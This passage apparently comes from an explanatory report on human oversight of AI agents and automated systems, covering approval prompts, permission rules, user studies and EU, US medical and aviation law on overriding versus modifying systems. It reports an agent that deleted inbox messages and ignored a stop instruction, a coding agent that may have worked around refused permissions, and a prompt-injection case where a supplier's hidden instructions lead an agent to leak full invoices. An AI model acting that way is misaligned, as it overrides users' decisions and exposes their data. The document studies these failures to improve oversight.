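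When a reviewer replaces a tool call in the mode LangChain recommends, LangChain's software adds a note for the model by default. The note identifies the replacement as deliberate, shows what ran instead, and includes the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can reword or remove the note.

Recording the edited call as the agent's own avoids the mismatch, but it makes the history false. Suppose the agent proposes to email a discount to 500 customers, and the manager cuts the list to one customer as a test. If the conversation shows that the agent chose to email one customer, the model may treat the job as finished. A note saying that the manager cut the list could prompt it to ask about the other 499. The false history would also hide the disagreement from anyone who later used the conversation as a log, and could mislead a model trained on it.

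A note therefore seems the best default, though neither company reports testing the alternatives. LangChain still advises operators to keep their edits small, because a large edit may lead the model to rethink its approach, repeat an action or do something unexpected. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

### Why a typed instruction is not an enforced override

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

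A written instruction to the agent is text in the conversation. It changes which tool calls the model is likely to propose, but the software doesn't check the next call against it. The software enforces an approval requirement by holding the call until a person responds, whatever the model has written. Similarly, a button that ends the program works even if the model would have kept going after a message telling it to stop.

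Rejecting a tool call blocks only that call. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. One had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner believed the agent had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may instead have found a permitted way to do the job, but the practitioner couldn't tell which had happened.

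If the coat manager refuses the deletion query, the agent might write a script that deletes the same orders. The shop can prevent the deletion, whatever method the agent tries, by giving it a database account without permission to delete. Salerno and colleagues suggest tools should let users distinguish between refusing an action and refusing a whole approach.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of the agent's "auto mode". In this mode, a model reviews actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic introduced it partly to reduce approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they pile up.

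Like an override rate, the acceptance rate doesn't measure how good the decisions are. If 5 of every 100 requests are harmful, users who refuse 7 of every 100 may have refused all of the harmful ones or none.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent proceed with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. This suggests that people move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching the agent and stepping in (being "on the loop"). But Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the comparison doesn't prove that individuals changed their habits, because people who keep using a tool may differ from those who give up early.

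Interruption works well against an agent that spends several minutes heading in the wrong direction, but it is much less useful against a deletion that takes a second.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

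Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest testing one possible explanation, that developers who watch the agent's output pay less attention to its requests for approval.

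These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it may be sensible. People seem to save their attention for riskier requests. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

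Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. If a tool turned ten hurried approvals into a permanent rule, it would apply those decisions to cases the user never considered.

### Rules that settle requests in advance

A standing rule can settle some requests in advance, which means fewer prompts, but it doesn't edit the model's policy. When the coat shop banned prices above 90 euros, the optimiser chose another price within the limit. A rule against deleting files, by contrast, takes effect only after the model proposes a deletion. It blocks the call without choosing a replacement, and the model may propose another deletion later. The rule can affect the model's choices indirectly if the software adds the refusal to the conversation.

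The software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program in which a language model sorts tools into categories, such as sending or deleting, by reading their names, descriptions and permitted inputs. In a simulation of rules that banned each category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It classifies each tool as a whole, so it can't tell harmless uses of a general-purpose tool from dangerous ones. Yan considers it too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

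### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Yan then tested whether people without a software background protect themselves better by setting rules. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and personal errands. They all saw the same 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport.

The other seven went beyond what the user asked for. The agent tried to phone the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, announce the trip publicly, and read bank transactions and private messages.

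One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions before the study, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Yan sorted the actions into categories by hand, so the sorting program's errors couldn't affect the results.

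| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups. Standing rules led to fewer prompts than approving each action, but the time saved could have been due to chance.

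The rules had little effect because most of them deferred the decision to a prompt. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 excessive actions in total. Their rules automatically blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent the other 199 to a prompt, where participants approved 133.

It is less clear why they approved so many. The approval rate may be higher partly because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked, and they would probably have refused. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if we count every action that a rule blocked as a refusal and every action that a rule allowed as an approval, participants would have approved 148 of the 245 actions (60%), compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Setting a rule may have made people feel that the agent had already passed a check, but the experiment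 didn't test this.

Yan recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. This doesn't seem to have caused the result, because the gap was 25 points among the people assigned at random, although only 16 of them had set rules.

Some participants could have set stricter rules without blocking any necessary action. Both actions that involved private information were excessive, and "never" would have blocked them, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that blocked the least.

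Participants set too few firm rules for the experiment to show that such rules protect people badly. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted any action the user hadn't requested as excessive, and some people might welcome $12 of travel insurance. Sessions took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so the results may not apply to someone who supervises an agent for months.

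Yan suggests showing people which requests an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as one for messages to a particular person. The experiment didn't test either idea.

### Prompts that show consequences

Even someone who reads every approval prompt can miss a harmful action if the evidence lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

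Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that shows the user the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one. In this case, the auditor would receive an attachment containing material from the full invoices. A separate monitor determines this effect from a record of what the tools did, without relying on the agent's account. The prompt also includes the user's original restriction and links to the evidence, but the user decides whether the action breaks that restriction.

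An experiment with 80 volunteers compared this prompt with three others. Each volunteer used one kind of prompt for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Inputs, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
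| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence prompt may therefore be no better than a log that contains the same facts. Wu and colleagues also propose previewing an action's effects, but they list the benefit as a hypothesis because their survey didn't test it.

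Tool calls usually lack a forecast, and a consequence statement partly serves as one. If the operator changes the action, the statement needs updating, as the coat shop's forecast does.

The statement can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues showed participants only correct statements, so they didn't test whether people would notice an error. Half of the requests were unsafe, presumably far more than in ordinary use, and people may read less carefully when nearly every request is harmless.

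In simulated attacks on two small language models, the monitor worked without a person and blocked any action it classified as unsafe or couldn't assess. This cut the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When the monitor could see only part of what the tools did, the same rule reduced completion of harmless tasks to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending actions the monitor can't assess to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

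### Long tasks and actions that nobody can undo

Stating the consequence didn't help with the most complicated sequences, where the violation depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues think a diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better, but they haven't tested either.

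Checking a long task partway through could catch an error before other work depends on it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. That preference doesn't establish that people catch more mistakes when they confirm intermediate steps.

A mistaken approval is less serious if the user can undo the action. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of practitioners were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. One interviewee preferred to do necessary deletions personally and kept backups. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action, and Wu and colleagues propose checkpoints that let developers restore an earlier state. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can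 cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. None of the three studies measured whether these proposals reduce harm.

Undo works best on things the software controls. It can restore a file from a backup, but it can't reverse the effects of an email someone has already read. Reading can also be irreversible, because once an agent has read private messages, their contents are in the conversation, and the agent may already have passed them to another tool.

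Reversing an early step in a long task can also leave later steps wrong. Suppose the agent deletes the old orders, calculates customer discounts from the rest and emails the discounts. Restoring the orders doesn't correct the emails. The conversation also still contains the result "Deleted 42 rows", so the agent will carry on as if the orders were gone unless the software adds a note or returns the conversation to an earlier point.

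Faults in the approval software matter more when an action is irreversible. LangChain warns that if an operator answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the others may run while the screen still shows their requests as pending. If the operator answers those requests again, the tools run twice, which is harmless when a tool saves an archive but not when it pays a supplier.

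A designer can sometimes avoid the irreversible action. The coat shop could let its agent move old orders to a separate table but not delete them. The manager could check the table a month later and delete it.

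## What do laws and standards say about overriding a system and about changing it?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a bank employee who overturns an AI system's decision on one loan is using the system. A bank that retrains the system may become legally responsible for it, as if the bank had built it. Rules for medical devices in the United States and for aircraft in Europe make a similar distinction between using a system and changing it.

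The AI Act's main product rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, rank job applicants or keep a lift safe. They wouldn't normally cover a program that prices coats. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online edition of the Act, defines "operator" as any of several kinds of business, including providers, deployers and importers. A loan officer who supervises a system is therefore not legally an operator. The Act describes this overseer as someone "to whom human oversight is assigned".

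### Overriding an output

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

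The provider can build these controls into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The controls must be "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that an override makes no sense for a safety function that acts within milliseconds.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides for overriding a system's output, but does not specify whether the overseer replaces a prediction or an action. Article 3 counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. A loan officer can therefore override an output either by changing an applicant's predicted risk of default or by granting a loan that the system refused.

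For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

### When a change makes the deployer a provider

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

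Suppose a bank buys a system that predicts each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone above 5%.

| What the bank does | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| A loan officer grants one loan that the system refused | Ordinary use, which Article 14 provides for |
| A loan officer corrects one applicant's income, and the prediction changes | Ordinary use |
| The bank raises the threshold to 8%, within a range the provider assessed | A planned change, so not a substantial modification |
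| The bank retrains the model on its own customers, which the provider did not plan for | A substantial modification if it affects compliance, for example by making the model less accurate |
| The bank adapts the system to screen job applicants | Probably a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed |

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. The bank then needs a new conformity assessment, even if nobody else will ever use the modified system. The assessment may be manageable, because under *Article 43* providers of most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, assess their own systems without an outside body. But the bank would still have to produce technical documentation and run a quality management system for a model it didn't design.

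The original provider has to help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified that this means handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. An original provider that doesn't cooperate risks a fine.

### Does the Act require the two controls to be separate?

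Separating overrides from changes to the system is prudent. If loan officers can override decisions but can't change the model or its threshold, their everyday work is unlikely to turn the bank into a provider, though it might if the same screen also lets them retrain the model.

However, these articles do not require the model to be read-only. A provider can let deployers adjust thresholds, or even retrain the model, if its original assessment covers those changes. An overseer can also satisfy Article 14 by editing a prediction. The Act therefore gives deployers a reason to separate overriding an action from editing the prediction or the policy, but does not require them to do so.

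Keeping the model read-only doesn't always protect a deployer from becoming a provider. A company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, even if it changes no code. The same happens if it repurposes a general-purpose AI agent to rank job applicants, because the new use makes the system high-risk. If the agent's original provider had clearly ruled out such uses, that provider doesn't have to share its documentation.

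The text is less clear about overrides that amount to a general rule. Suppose the bank tells its loan officers to overturn every refusal of an applicant whose predicted risk is below 8%. This has the same effect as raising the threshold, but the software hasn't changed, so the definition of a substantial modification doesn't obviously apply. Yet officers who follow a blanket instruction are hardly deciding what to do in a "particular situation". US probation officers did much the same when they followed a general policy of raising the risk levels of people convicted of sex offences.

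If a deployer builds its own override component, inserting this new software between the model and the loan database might count as a change of architecture. The risk is lower if the provider specified the component as an oversight measure.

Official guidelines could settle such cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper published by the think tank CERRE in June 2026, notes that the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Omnibus also added deployers' duties to the topics on which the Commission is tasked with writing guidelines, but it sets no deadline for that guidance or for the guidance on human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14, but a national agency can't decide how courts in other countries will interpret the Act.

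### Logs, overseers and systems that keep learning

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short to judge how most loans turn out, since a borrower may default years later.

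The Act doesn't list the fields an override log must contain. Its requirement that logs identify the people who checked a result applies only to remote biometric identification. A regulator might well decide that overrides should be recorded, but a bank that stored only its final decisions could argue that it had followed the wording. To learn whether its officers' overrides are sound, the bank has to record more than the Act clearly requires.

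Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An acceptance target like the coat manager's 95% would arguably take away that authority.

Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If overrides feed into retraining, the provider has good reason to describe that process, because this exception may not otherwise cover drift caused by users' corrections.

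Article 15 adds that providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. If a lender's model refuses people from one district, for example, the lender will never collect evidence that they repay. The wording fits the case of the repaired pumps less well, because the technician's overrides, not the system's output, distorted the failure data. The European Commission's *Recital 155* relies on monitoring after sale to catch the risks from systems that keep learning. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

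### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

A system already on the market before the new date when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank can therefore override an older system's decisions indefinitely without bringing it under the rules, but a major redesign would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

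Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Without it, providers have to work out for themselves what effective oversight means for their product.

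Machinery and aviation follow their own laws. The Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime and gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Aviation regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components, but Article 14 doesn't apply directly to an autopilot.

### Medical software in the United States

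The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

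Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated model still finds at least 90% of strokes in a test set kept separate from the training data. The company could release a new version that finds 93% and passes the plan's other tests, but would have to keep the old version in service if the new one found only 88%. Extending the software to children would fall outside this plan and need its own review, however well the model performed.

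The plan covers changes to the device, not a doctor's decision about a patient. US device law leaves doctors free to use their judgement in treating patients, so a doctor who disagrees with the stroke software can order another test or ignore the alert, and no plan has to list either as a modification.

Tandem's Control-IQ software predicts a diabetic person's blood glucose 30 minutes ahead and automatically adjusts their insulin pump. The wearer can give an extra dose or switch off the automatic adjustment without altering the prediction algorithm. The wearer can also change personal settings, such as the usual hourly dose, which affect how the software acts from then on. This is a policy edit by an ordinary user, and it's acceptable because the manufacturer designed and tested the device with those settings.

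By contrast, a hospital that rewrote the algorithm could take on a manufacturer's duties, because US rules treat anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer. The AI Act has a closely similar rule, under which a deployer can become a provider, but an outside regulator is more likely to review the changed device under the US rules.

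### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI partly by how much authority people keep. At level 1, AI assists a person, for example by displaying information or suggesting a route. At level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system may carry out some decisions itself. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) divides level 3, advanced automation, into level 3A, where a person can override the system's decisions and actions, and level 3B, where nobody can. A system that takes over after the pilot loses consciousness might belong in 3B.

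The levels describe control over actions, and none of them gives the pilot access to the model. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only levels 1 and 2, and only models that engineers train and freeze before approval. If the manufacturer later trains a new version on pilots' overrides, that version is a design change.

EU rules class a change to an aircraft's design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. EASA approves major changes, except for some that it lets approved design organisations approve. Those organisations can also approve minor changes within their remit. A company that didn't design the aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change.

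Conventional autopilots already follow this pattern. Under EASA's standards for large aeroplanes, each pilot must be able to disengage the autopilot quickly, and doing so under normal conditions must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. The limit on disturbance is the aviation counterpart of bumpless transfer in a factory.

| | Who may override | Who may change the model | Review of a change |
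|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the EU | Overseers the deployer assigns | The provider, or a company that takes on its duties | New conformity assessment for a substantial modification, often by the provider itself |
| Medical devices in the US | Doctors, and patients where the device allows it | The manufacturer, or a remanufacturer | Company tests for changes within an authorised plan, and FDA review for other significant changes |
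| Aircraft in the EU | Pilots, as far as the design allows | The certificate holder, or another company with its own approval | EASA or an approved design organisation |

In all three fields, a person can override a single action without prior review, but a change to the model needs testing and sometimes outside approval.

### Can overseers do what the law expects of them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they have two problems. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies also make it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm, because an agency can point to the person supervising it. If the algorithm then causes harm, that person may get the blame, although the officials who bought it and the company that built it had far more control over how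 it worked.

The field studies of overrides support much of the first point, since many bail judges and merchants made results worse. Mitchell and colleagues extend the criticism to AI agents, observing that companies tell users to audit outputs for mistakes but give them almost no means of doing so. They also cite the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

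The text of the AI Act addresses some of these objections. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on a system's output, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Deployers must choose competent overseers and support them, but Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The bank could run a comparable test by planting known errors among the system's decisions and counting how many the loan officers correct.

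Other researchers want to make the overseer's job feasible. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. An override button supplies only the power to change the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important moments, rotating overseers before their attention fades, and training that keeps up their skills in the underlying work. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased and proposes institutions to check them as well.

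These proposals are compatible with Green's, because he objects to treating an overseer as proof that a system is safe, and people can have an override without anyone treating it as proof. The Act also treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Article 14 aims it particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so under the Act human oversight doesn't excuse an inaccurate model.

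Separating overrides from edits can also make the division of blame fairer. A loan officer who can change only one decision at a time can't fix a model that misjudges thousands of applicants, so the people who can fix it should remain responsible for it. The officer might reasonably be held responsible for approving an obviously wrong refusal, but only if they had enough time and information to notice the error.
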